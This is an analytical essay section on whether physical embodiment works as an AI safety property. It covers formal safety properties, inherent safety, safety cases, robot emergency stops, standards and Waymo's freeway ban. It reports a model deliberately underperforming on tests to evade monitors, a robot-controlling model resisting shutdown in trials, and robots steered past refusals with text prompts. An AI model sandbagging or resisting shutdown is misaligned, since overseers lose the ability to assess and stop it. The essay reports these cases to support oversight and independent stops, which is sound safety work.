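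| Who did the tasks | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without AI (2025) | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude (2025) | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (2026) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly 38 times as fast as the people without AI. It needed about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude the year before, and much of its code worked on the first try. The improvement came with general progress in Anthropic's models, which the company had made no special effort to train for robotics.

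Claude still couldn't make the robot bring the ball back. People using a hand-held controller managed this after some practice. They saw the ball drift off course, connected the error with what they had just done, and adjusted the next push. This is the kind of feedback that Touchette and Lloyd's theorem describes. It is hard to program in advance, and the human teams of 2025 had also failed to do so.

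But a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made the robot fetch the ball by itself. The legs, camera and motors were therefore good enough for the task, and Claude lacked the skill to use them. This supports the reader who told Kording that robots may be limited more by intelligence than by hardware, at least for this robot and this ball. Ilie and colleagues think the Claude models of mid-2026 could very probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

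These are small experiments by a company testing its own product. The first had one team in each condition, and the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people. The second had three runs. Most of the work Claude did so quickly was programming, in which the robot was an unfamiliar device to connect to. Neither experiment tested low-level motor control, the rapid adjustment of individual joints that keeps a robot on its feet or lets a hand hold an egg. The manufacturer's software already handled this for walking. The results provide little evidence about how well Claude could control a body that came without such software, and none about whether it could build or repair one.

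### Which bottlenecks held

The bottlenecks that disappeared fastest were cognitive, though they arose in work with physical equipment. Claude failed to connect to an unfamiliar robot in August 2025 but did it in minutes in June 2026. In the summer of 2025, models misled novices about their materials, and about a year later their successors got several of the same points right. In both cases observers could easily have mistaken the problem for a physical one. Anyone who wants to rely on a physical limit should first find out how much of it would disappear if the system were better informed.

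Progress on physical handling was slower, and came mainly where people had rearranged the work to suit machines. Ginkgo's robots can run thousands of reactions because every sample sits in a standard plate. They can't take over an animal laboratory, and people still have to fetch the supplies. The beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues were physically able to do the work but lacked practice, and AI did not make up for that in eight weeks. It may do so later by other means. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. A model that watches through a camera and demonstrates each movement would be closer to a teacher than the text conversations of 2025 were.

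Waiting for results has been the most persistent of these limits. Experiments on cells, chemical reactions and patients take time, and AI has mostly worked around the delay by running many experiments at once or by needing fewer of them.

These results give the fourth premise mixed support. Some limits lasted less than a year, while others have barely changed and may take decades to overcome, even setting aside how many robots there are and how long they last. Planning is difficult because the two kinds of limit look alike beforehand. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, and few people who watched Claude fail to connect to a robot would have predicted a thirty-eightfold advantage over an unaided team within a year.

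The third premise has weaker support. The best evidence for it is the laboratory trial, in which about 94% of the novices failed. But nine of the 153 succeeded, five of them without AI. The trial made the work easier by providing a fully equipped laboratory and simplifying some tasks, and completing it falls far short of causing an epidemic. Even so, an obstacle that stops most beginners does not stop everyone, and it hardly affects trained biologists, who already have the practice. Whether such an obstacle counts as a safety property depends on how many people try and what other obstacles they face.

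Slow experiments also delay protection. A new medicine must go through years of trials to show that it is safe and effective for nearly everyone who takes it, while someone who wants to do harm has no such standard to meet. If AI speeds up the design of both medicines and weapons but testing stays as slow as before, the delay will mainly affect medicines. Attacks on computers face hardly any delay, since attackers can test them on a copy of the software.

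## When a limit counts as a safety property

The conclusion of the argument from physical embedding is that dependence on the physical world is a safety property. Computer scientists, engineers and AI safety researchers already use this term, or similar ones, to mean more than an incidental obstacle.

### Events that never happen

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of claim that people might want to prove about a program. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a claim that something must happen, such as the program eventually finishing.

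In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a store with room for b of them, while another takes messages out. If n is the number of messages in the store, the safety property is

0 ≤ n ≤ b

so neither process ever adds to a full store or takes from an empty one. The two run at the same time, and their steps can mix in far too many ways for anyone to test them all. Lamport instead proves that the condition is true at the start and that no single step can make it false. The awkward moment comes when the first process has checked that there is room but hasn't yet added its message. The second may act in between, but it can only take messages out, so there is still room. The proof covers every possible run, including those that nobody will ever observe. It does depend on an assumption about the computer, which is that reading or changing a counter happens in one indivisible step.

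Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. Let P be the set of runs that have the property, σ an infinite run, and σᵢ the first i states of that run. P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that

σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

A safety property is violated at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. If the traffic lights at a crossroads show green in both directions at once, a recording will show when it happened. A liveness property, such as "the robot arm eventually lets go", can't be refuted by any finite recording, because the good event may still be to come. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot arm lets go within half a second", turns it into a safety property, which is much more useful for protecting someone whose hand is in the gripper.

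The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. A limit can therefore make a machine perfectly safe by making it useless, but people won't keep paying for a machine like that.

### Removing the hazard

Engineers ask how a design prevents the bad event. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz traces systematic study of this question to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, because each pass through the process converted only a little of it and the rest had to be recycled. Engineers would normally add equipment to control such a hazard. Kletz argued for using so little of the dangerous material, or such a harmless substitute, that a leak hardly matters. His slogan was "what you don't have, can't leak". AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer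 Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the much older example of building a village on high ground instead of protecting it from the river with dikes.

Kletz uses fire protection to explain how inherent safety differs from other kinds. A water spray is an active measure, since someone or something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive because it needs no switch, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that doesn't burn. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, ranks measures in a similar order. Designers should first remove or reduce hazards through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn users about any remaining risk.

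Some nuclear reactors limit themselves in this way. The fuel of a TRIGA research reactor contains hydrogen, which slows neutrons and so helps them split more uranium atoms. When the fuel heats up, the hydrogen slows neutrons less effectively, and the reaction dies down in a fraction of a second even if nobody moves a control rod.

This protects against a runaway reaction but not against every reactor accident. Kletz notes that radioactive decay still produces about 6% of a power reactor's full heat after a shutdown, and this heat must be removed. Newer designs for water-cooled reactors can remove it by convection alone, because hot water rises from the core to a steam generator well above it. At Three Mile Island, the American plant that had a serious accident in 1979, the core was only slightly below the steam generator and loops in the pipes filled with steam, so convection could not work.

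### Limiting what a system can do

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the standard distinction in AI safety between capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes confining the system, restricting its intellect or information, and installing tripwires that shut it down. Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure, because people who build a superintelligence will presumably want to use it, and a system restricted enough to be safe may be too restricted to be useful.

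Physical embedding belongs with capability control, since it would limit an AI system regardless of the system's goals. But "control" suggests that someone is in charge of the limit, and nobody decided, for example, that cells should take a night to grow.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that can be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting during a particular period. The paper compares these arguments to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), may be in jail (control) or may be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

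An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A model on an isolated computer therefore has only a control argument for its safety, because it would be more dangerous if somebody connected it to a network.

To make an inability argument, testers first list ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they devise a harmless "proxy task" that the system should be able to do if it could do the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, that a system able to earn money and copy itself across the internet should be able to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. If the system still fails after developers have trained it on human demonstrations of the proxy task, they can infer that it can't do the dangerous task either.

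Clymer and colleagues rated such tests strong on practicality and on the confidence they could give, but weak on scalability. They expected that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would also have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones would need other arguments.

### Developers move from inability to safeguards

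The prediction came true in biology within a year. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said until about mid-2025 that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Between May and August, all four acknowledged that their strongest models might have them, and began to rely on filters and on security against model theft.

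Some arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a capability survived. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) relied on safeguards to keep people from making known chemical and biological weapons with Claude's help. For novel weapons, it relied on the judgement that Claude was not yet capable enough to help, and it listed only continued capability monitoring as a current protection. It also argued that Claude was far from able to automate research in key fields. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk.

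Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that by June the judgement on novel weapons had become "much less clear" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic again concluded that a new model, Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need. It cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Anthropic does describe weapons production as skill-intensive and prone to failure, but it based its conclusion entirely on cognitive weaknesses, the kind that has tended to disappear fastest.

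*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, supports the conclusion but raises concerns about how few experts were behind it. Perhaps fewer than ten took part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human competitors may have had two to ten times the model's resources.

OpenAI gave up an inability argument about computer attacks in less than four weeks. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 3 September, OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached that level and announced the model's release with stronger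 safeguards.

The same overview reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is a problem for inability arguments in general.

### Five tests

Together, these three traditions suggest five tests for whether a limit is a safety property.

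1. The limit rules out a named harm. Lamport could prove nothing until he had said which event must never happen.
2. It holds whatever the system aims at. A proof about a program covers every run, and Clymer and colleagues assume that some models and users will pursue the best harmful strategy available to them.
3. It holds as capability grows. This is where Clymer and colleagues found inability arguments weak.
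4. Neither the system nor its owners' ordinary incentives remove it. Kletz's insulation fails here, since crews have good reasons to take it off.
5. People can measure its margin, meaning the distance between what the system can do and what the harm would require. Clymer and colleagues recommend tracking this with easier versions of the dangerous task.

A self-limiting reactor passes all five tests if the named harm is a runaway reaction. Hot fuel behaves the same way whether the operator is careful, careless or malicious, and a cleverer control program can't change that. The owner would have to replace the fuel to remove the limit and would gain nothing by it. Engineers can also measure how much the reaction slows with each degree of heating. The result holds only for the approved fuel and for changes within the range the designers allowed. It doesn't cover heat from radioactive decay.

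A toy robot too weak to injure anyone does nearly as well. If it weighs half a kilogram and rolls at half a metre per second, its energy of motion (½mv²) is 0.06 joules, a small fraction of what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A 60-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second has about a thousand times as much. New software can't make the toy's motor stronger than its parts allow, and an engineer can measure the motor on a bench without trusting the robot to do its best in a test. But the safety claim has to be limited to injury by the robot's own force. The toy might still knock over a candle, and if it has an internet connection, its weak motor doesn't limit what it might do online. The incentives are also less reassuring than for the reactor, because many people would like a robot strong enough to carry the shopping, and the next model may be one.

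Suppose software limits a car to 120 kilometres an hour. The limiter prevents only some of the harm, because a crash at 120 can easily kill. It works on every driver, human or AI, except those who can change the software. Improving the driver's programming skills therefore weakens the limit, but would make no difference if the car's engine were too small to go faster. Owners who want more speed also pay mechanics to remove limiters. The speedometer makes it easy to see how close the car is to the limit.

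A novice's lack of laboratory skill is a weaker obstacle to harms such as making a dangerous virus than it seems. A determined person can practise for longer than a volunteer in a trial, or recruit someone who already has the skill. Better models may also teach better, and developers have a commercial incentive to sell a good laboratory tutor. The margin of safety is also hard to measure, as the main trial showed.

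The number of people who try also matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 5.2%, the completion rate of the AI group in that trial, the chance of at least one success passes one half at 13 attempts and reaches 93% at 50. These figures are not forecasts, because the trial's tasks were much easier than making a weapon, but they show that an obstacle that stops nearly everyone can still fail to prevent the event when there are many attempts.

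The speed of light, by contrast, is a limit that no aim, ability or incentive will ever remove, but it isn't tied to a particular harm, so there is no margin to measure. Sometimes we can specify a harm that it prevents. For example, a signal from Earth takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so an AI system on Earth could not chase an astronaut around a Martian base by steering a rover remotely. That protection ends once someone gives the rover a computer good enough to steer it without help from Earth.

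| Limit | Names a harm | Holds for any aim | Holds as capability grows | Survives incentives | Measurable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-limiting reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak toy robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Software speed limiter | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Novice's lack of skill | Yes | Partly | No | No | Poorly |
| Speed of light | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

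The toy robot and the novice are both harmless because they lack something, but a better teacher can give the novice skill, while more intelligence doesn't improve the part that makes the toy weak. Physical embedding covers limits as different as these, so it can't pass or fail the tests as a whole.

### Embodiment as a built-in safety feature

The essay *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* goes much further, suggesting that a body may be the universe's own safety feature for intelligent beings. A body keeps experience comprehensible because its senses take in one stream of events from one place. It also keeps action manageable, since a person who wants to move a cup has to send nerve signals, contract muscles and overcome the cup's inertia. On this view, an intelligence spread across a network would lose both restraints. The essay recommends making embodiment a deliberate design principle.

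A robot whose AI model runs entirely on its onboard computer can't be in a thousand banks at once, as copies of a software agent could. An engineer who chose this design for that reason, and made sure the robot couldn't send its model elsewhere, would have a much better safety argument than one who only pointed out that the robot had a body.

A software agent's commands pass through cables, bank computers and hired workers, so it has physical buffers too. The essay is therefore wrong to treat the alternative to an embodied AI as a mind that turns thought directly into action. A software agent does avoid being confined to one place, but so does a robot run from a data centre.

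The essay's "Efficiency Paradox" also undermines its own case. It describes how developers keep making AI smaller, cheaper and less dependent on particular hardware, and warns that they may be removing its natural limits in the process. If that is right, embodiment fails the fourth test, because ordinary incentives are leading owners to remove it. It would work as a safeguard only if somebody insisted on it despite those incentives.

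### Accidental limits and the time they buy

The general objection to counting an accidental inability as a safeguard is that nobody designed it to prevent the harm, so nobody is responsible for keeping it, and it can disappear as a side effect of some unrelated improvement. Kletz describes a company that copied an existing plant with one minor change, spacing the floors ten feet apart instead of eight. The extra height was just enough to stop a convection current that had been helping the original plant. The company lost only some efficiency, but a plant could lose an accidental safety feature in the same way.

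The objection is correct about what accidental limits are, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they are worthless. A temporary limit postpones the harm, and people can use the delay to build something that lasts. Suppose the limit will hold for T years, a lasting defence takes D years to build, and people start building it in s years' time. The period without protection is then

max(0, s + D − T)

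If the limit lasts three years and the defence takes two, people who start now finish a year early. If they wait two years, they are unprotected for one year. If they wait until the limit fails, they are unprotected for two years, the same as if they had started at once with no limit, so the limit has delayed that period without shortening it.

Developers have sometimes used such time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to a Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Fable 5, with new safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When the safeguards trigger, an older, less capable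 model answers instead. This is still an inability, but the developer chose it and can maintain it. OpenAI used its few weeks in August to test Astra's safeguards harder and to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

These defences are the kind engineers add while leaving the hazard in place, so they can go missing, like Kletz's insulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology filters. The novice's lack of manual skill is a flawed safeguard, but it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to switch it on.

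The delay is also hard to use well if nobody knows how long it will last. In the formula, people choose s but have to guess T. A measurable margin helps because people can watch it shrink and start in time. For robots, a data sheet can often give that warning, since manufacturers usually advertise stronger motors. For laboratory skill, where trials are slow, the warning may come too late.

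## Stopping and restraining robots

A robot's body puts measurable limits on what it can do. A 70-kilogram humanoid that walks at 1.5 metres per second and whose battery lasts two hours can't push harder than its motors allow, and it will stop within 11 kilometres of its charger. A software agent has no such range limit, because it can start work on a computer in another country within a second.

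The body also adds ways to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues warn that the embodiment gain a model gets from sensors and motors may also turn two familiar faults of language models into physical dangers: making things up and giving way to prompts that talk them out of their safety training. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) organises a survey of more than 500 papers around the same trade-off, called "capability-risk duality". An attacker can only deceive a face-recognition lock about what it sees. If the machine is a museum guide that holds conversations, the attacker can also target its reasoning. An attacker can interfere with a driverless car's route, and may be able to make a robot arm move in ways that injure someone.

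The fifth premise is that people, not the system, control the limits. For robots, this therefore depends on whether people can set and enforce the limits on the body, and on whether those limits cover the harms that the body adds.

### Four restraints

The emergency stop on a factory robot is typically a red button that breaks an electrical circuit. In the simplest version, this cuts the power to the motors at once, and springs push brakes onto the joints. In another version, the motors bring the machine to rest before the power goes off. Somebody has to notice the problem and reach the button in time. The organiser who switched off the runaway robot dog in Project Fetch had less than five seconds to act.

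Limits on power and force work without anyone noticing anything. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016 for robots that share space with factory workers, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, explain, tabulates how much force, pressure and energy different parts of the human body can take. For a brief blow to the chest, the energy limit is about 1.6 joules. The humanoid above carries

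½mv² = ½ × 70 × 1.5² ≈ 79 joules

when it walks. Not all of that goes into a person it bumps into, because the person moves back and the robot keeps some of its speed. The energy available to do damage is ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) combines the two masses. The specification treats the chest as a mass of 40 kilograms, so μ is about 25 kilograms and the energy is about 29 joules, or 18 times the limit. To stay within it, the robot would have to slow down to 0.35 metres per second, roughly a quarter of its walking pace. This treats the robot as one rigid lump, and padding or springy joints would help, but it shows why engineers can't simply apply the rules for a light arm to a machine as heavy as a person.

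A fence keeps people away from a robot. Where workers need to go in and out, a light beam can replace part of the fence and stop the arm when someone crosses it. Engineers usually assume that a person walks in at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes half a second to stop, the beam has to be at least 0.8 metres from anything the arm can hit, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. This distance can be calculated because the arm's reach is fixed. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that industrial safety standards were developed for machines whose movements engineers could map in advance, which they can't do in a kitchen or a hospital ward. A driverless car's software similarly keeps it inside a mapped area, but only while the car's estimate of its position is accurate and the map matches the road.

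Battery life is the weakest of the four restraints. A battery that can supply 500 watts for two hours stores one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, and a dangerous collision takes a tiny fraction of that. A robot that has wandered off will stop when its battery runs out, but far too late to protect the people it meets before then. If the robot can plug itself in, battery life doesn't limit it unless someone controls the sockets.

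### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

Standards cover most of these restraints, but they are much more developed for fixed arms than for walking robots.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the work areas around them | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Industrial robots that work alongside people | Content absorbed into ISO 10218 in 2025 |
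| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes | 2014 edition in force, replacement in final draft |

Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for manufacturers. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the selector that switches a robot between operating modes should lock in each position, for example with a key, and allow only one mode per position. In one mode, the robot moves at reduced speed while a person controls it by hand. The new edition also adds a test of the greatest force a weak robot can exert, and cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety.

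That test matters because the edition divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, describes Class 1 as very weak robots that pose no significant hazard and so need less reliable safety controls, usually "performance level b". At that level, a safety function may fail dangerously up to once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. All stronger robots are in Class 2 and must meet the usual higher requirements. The previous edition generally required level d, which allows less than one such failure in a million hours.

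Even if each robot's safety function fails only once in a million hours, failures can be frequent across a large fleet. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a Chinese initiative to build the capacity to deploy humanoids "at the 10,000-unit scale" by the end of 2026. If 10,000 robots ran day and night and just met level d, a safety function could fail somewhere in the fleet about every four days. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a safety function only matters when something else has gone wrong, but how often a fleet needs another line of defence depends on its size as well as on each robot's reliability.

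Part 2 is for the companies that install robots and covers the whole work area. According to ANSI, American standards bodies have adopted both parts and added a third for the people who use the robots. However, ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, healthcare, military and police use, and any place open to the public, which are many of the settings where people imagine meeting a robot. It also doesn't cover the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a moving platform.

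No existing standard fully covers walking robots at industrial sites. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the trade association MTA posted for its members, ISO 10218 does not deal with moving around, the standard for driverless factory trucks excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Companies were already using such robots. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a components supplier that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. The draft will apply only where the public has restricted access or none, and a second part on installation has yet to follow.

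China may move faster. Xinhua reporters 周 and 张 (2026) write in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including separate ones for mechanical and electrical safety. ISO standards, by contrast, bind a company only where a law or a contract refers to them. But the Chinese standards are still only planned, so their detailed requirements don't exist yet.

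Researchers have been slow to take up existing standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most were about physical safety and far fewer were about standards or cybersecurity.

### When switching off is dangerous

All these restraints rely on a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the machine without it causing harm. This is easy for a fixed arm because its brakes clamp and hold it in place. The main worry is that someone may be trapped underneath it.

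A humanoid has no brakes that will keep it upright. ISO defines the robots covered by the balancing standard as ones that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". If cutting the power makes the 70-kilogram humanoid collapse and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases

mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 480 joules

This is six times the energy the robot had while walking, and as much as it would have running at 3.7 metres per second. The joints and the floor absorb part of it, but the robot could still badly hurt a person standing next to it, so pressing the emergency stop may itself create a serious danger.

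A robot that crouches before its power is cut falls with less energy, about 140 joules if its centre of mass has only 0.2 metres left to fall. But crouching takes time, sensors and working motors, and a humanoid that loses power falls over in about a second. A controlled stop is therefore possible only when most of the robot still works, which may not be the case in an emergency. Designers can also make the robot lighter, give it wheels and a wide base, or keep people further away than its height. Each of these makes a humanoid less useful in a room built for people.

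Similarly, a one-kilogram drone that loses power 50 metres up releases about 490 joules, slightly more than the falling humanoid, although air resistance dissipates some of that energy. Its safe state is on the ground, so it has to keep flying until it lands.

A driverless car can create a hazard by stopping in the wrong place. A driver following at 100 kilometres an hour needs roughly 100 metres to react and brake, so a car that halts in a freeway lane whenever its software is unsure may cause a crash. One that halts in a narrow street can hold up an ambulance. The car therefore has to pull over before stopping, which means driving a little further with whatever fault made stopping necessary.

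The safe state also depends on what the robot is doing. Freezing is harmless when a humanoid is holding an empty cup but could be disastrous when it is helping a patient out of bed, so an emergency stop button that always triggers the same response can't be right in both cases.

### Instructions that sound safe

Restraining a robot's body would matter less if developers could rely on its model to refuse dangerous instructions. Developers already train chatbots to refuse, but the methods work poorly for robots. Feng and colleagues explain that a text filter doesn't check whether a movement fits the room or the robot's joints, so an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action.

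*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for this. Ordinary language leaves out force, friction and timing, which determine whether a movement hurts someone. The same movement can also have different effects in different situations. Barez's example is pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Small errors also grow, because a robot that misjudges a cup's position will plan its next movement from the wrong place. Ma and colleagues add that robots rarely pass their uncertainty from one stage to the next, so they tend to continue at full speed when they should slow down and look again.

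Their last reason is that a series of safe actions may not be safe as a whole. A robot might unlock the garden gate to take out the bins and, an hour later, open the back door to let in some air. Neither action is dangerous alone, but together they give a toddler a way onto the road. Checking each command just before the robot carries it out would miss this.

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety from what they call semantic safety. Engineers can often define physical safety exactly, as staying out of a set of dangerous positions and speeds, and they can draw on decades of mathematics to keep a machine out of that set. Semantic safety depends on what things are and what people do with them, and nobody can list every unsafe case in advance. The paper's examples include a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old,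 and one that cleans a kitchen with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas.

This reduces what a weak body can guarantee. A robot that moves too slowly and gently to bruise anyone can still pour two bottles into a bucket. Limits on force and speed, like those on the toy robot in the previous section, always prevent injuries from the robot's own movements, whatever the instruction meant, but they don't prevent harm from mixing the bottles' contents. To prevent that, people have to rely on the model's judgement, on keeping dangerous things out of the robot's reach, or on someone being there to stop it.

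### A stop that the model can't change

The model's judgement and its willingness to stop are both unreliable at present. Barez and colleagues got a range of robots to do hazardous things using only text prompts, although the robots had refused openly malicious commands. Palisade Research's *Technical Report* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

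A stop must therefore not depend on software that the model can alter. This applies even if such behaviour turns out to be rare in better models, because a stop is meant for unexpected events. A button that opens the circuit feeding the motors works whatever the model's program does, while one that only sends a message asking the program to end depends on the program to comply.

Factories have used such circuits for fixed arms for decades. A balancing robot needs something more complicated because it has to lower itself before the power goes off. One solution is a second, much simpler computer with a fixed program that can make the robot crouch, cut the power and do little else. The model has to send every command through this computer and can't rewrite its program. The computer can therefore also block commands that would exceed a speed limit or move an arm into a forbidden area. Barez argues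 for safeguards of this kind, with zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake, so that safety doesn't depend on the AI being right. Feng and colleagues also recommend hardware that blocks unsafe commands while the robot is running.

Because the second computer runs a short fixed program, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a model with billions of adjustable numbers. They may even be able to prove a safety property in Lamport's sense, such as "the arm never moves faster than 0.25 metres per second near a person". The proof would still depend on the sensor that detects the person.

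People should be able to stop a strong robot without walking up to it, which usually requires a radio link. It is safer if the robot stops whenever it loses the signal, because otherwise a flat battery in the remote control would leave it unrestrained. The link that carries the robot's ordinary commands can also be attacked. Sinha and colleagues note that many models that control robots are too large to run on board and run in the cloud instead, which gives an attacker a chance to issue commands or tamper with what the robot sees. An independent stop circuit protects against this as well, because it works regardless of who sent the bad command.

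A stop designed this way does well on two of the five tests in the previous section. It works whatever the system's goals are, and greater intelligence doesn't help a model push current through an open switch. Incentives are a greater worry, because a stop that often triggers needlessly costs the owner money, and factory workers have long been known to tape down or bypass guards that slow their work.

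### Waymo's cars

Driverless cars are the largest test so far of how well people can restrain AI systems with bodies. Waymo's cars provide more than half a million rides a week. In November 2026, California took them off its freeways.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said nobody was hurt in either incident. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) declared the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

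It was the second pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had stopped freeway rides, made corrections and brought the service back gradually from late July. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the DMV's complaint of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite those corrections. Roadworks are difficult for any machine that relies on a map, because the map may not show how the road has changed.

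The same cars have a very good injury record. Sataua reports Waymo's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, broadly supports these figures. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and excludes minor scrapes that a human driver would not normally report to the police. The cars had 64 other crashes, or one every 780,000 miles. Their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

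Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on little data. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so miles from earlier years may be weak evidence about the present system. Much of the mileage comes from surface streets, since Waymo only began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025.

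A fleet can have a good average safety record and still pose an imminent hazard. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, and one who misreads a row of traffic cones does not affect the next. Waymo's cars all share the same software and its flaws, and three of them drove into the same closure on the same day. At freeway speed, a mistake that has so far hurt nobody could kill several road workers at once, and the DMV didn't have to wait for such deaths to appear in the statistics before acting.

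Shared software also makes a fleet easy to stop. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV barred the company's cars from the state's freeways by adding a restriction to its deployment permit, so officers didn't have to stop cars individually. Waymo extended the freeway restriction to the rest of the country. The cars kept operating on ordinary streets, where they have most of their experience. The ban stays until Waymo can show regulators that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

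Cars are easy to regulate in this way because they are large, visible and already subject to licensing. A passer-by can film one doing something foolish, as a driver did with the Waymo and the patrol cars. Federal crash reports are meant mainly to help regulators track defects and enforce recalls. However, IIHS found that companies must report crashes but not how far their cars have driven, so outsiders can work out a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

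### How much control people have over robots

The fifth premise has held up well for Waymo's cars. Within a week of the Burlingame incident, the authorities had withdrawn the cars from the roads where they were a hazard. But they acted through a company that obeyed the order, and no car had any tendency to resist. A permit restrains a robot's owner, so it would be little use against a machine that ignored its owner or an owner who ignored the law. In those cases people would need the independent stop and a safe place for the machine to come to rest.

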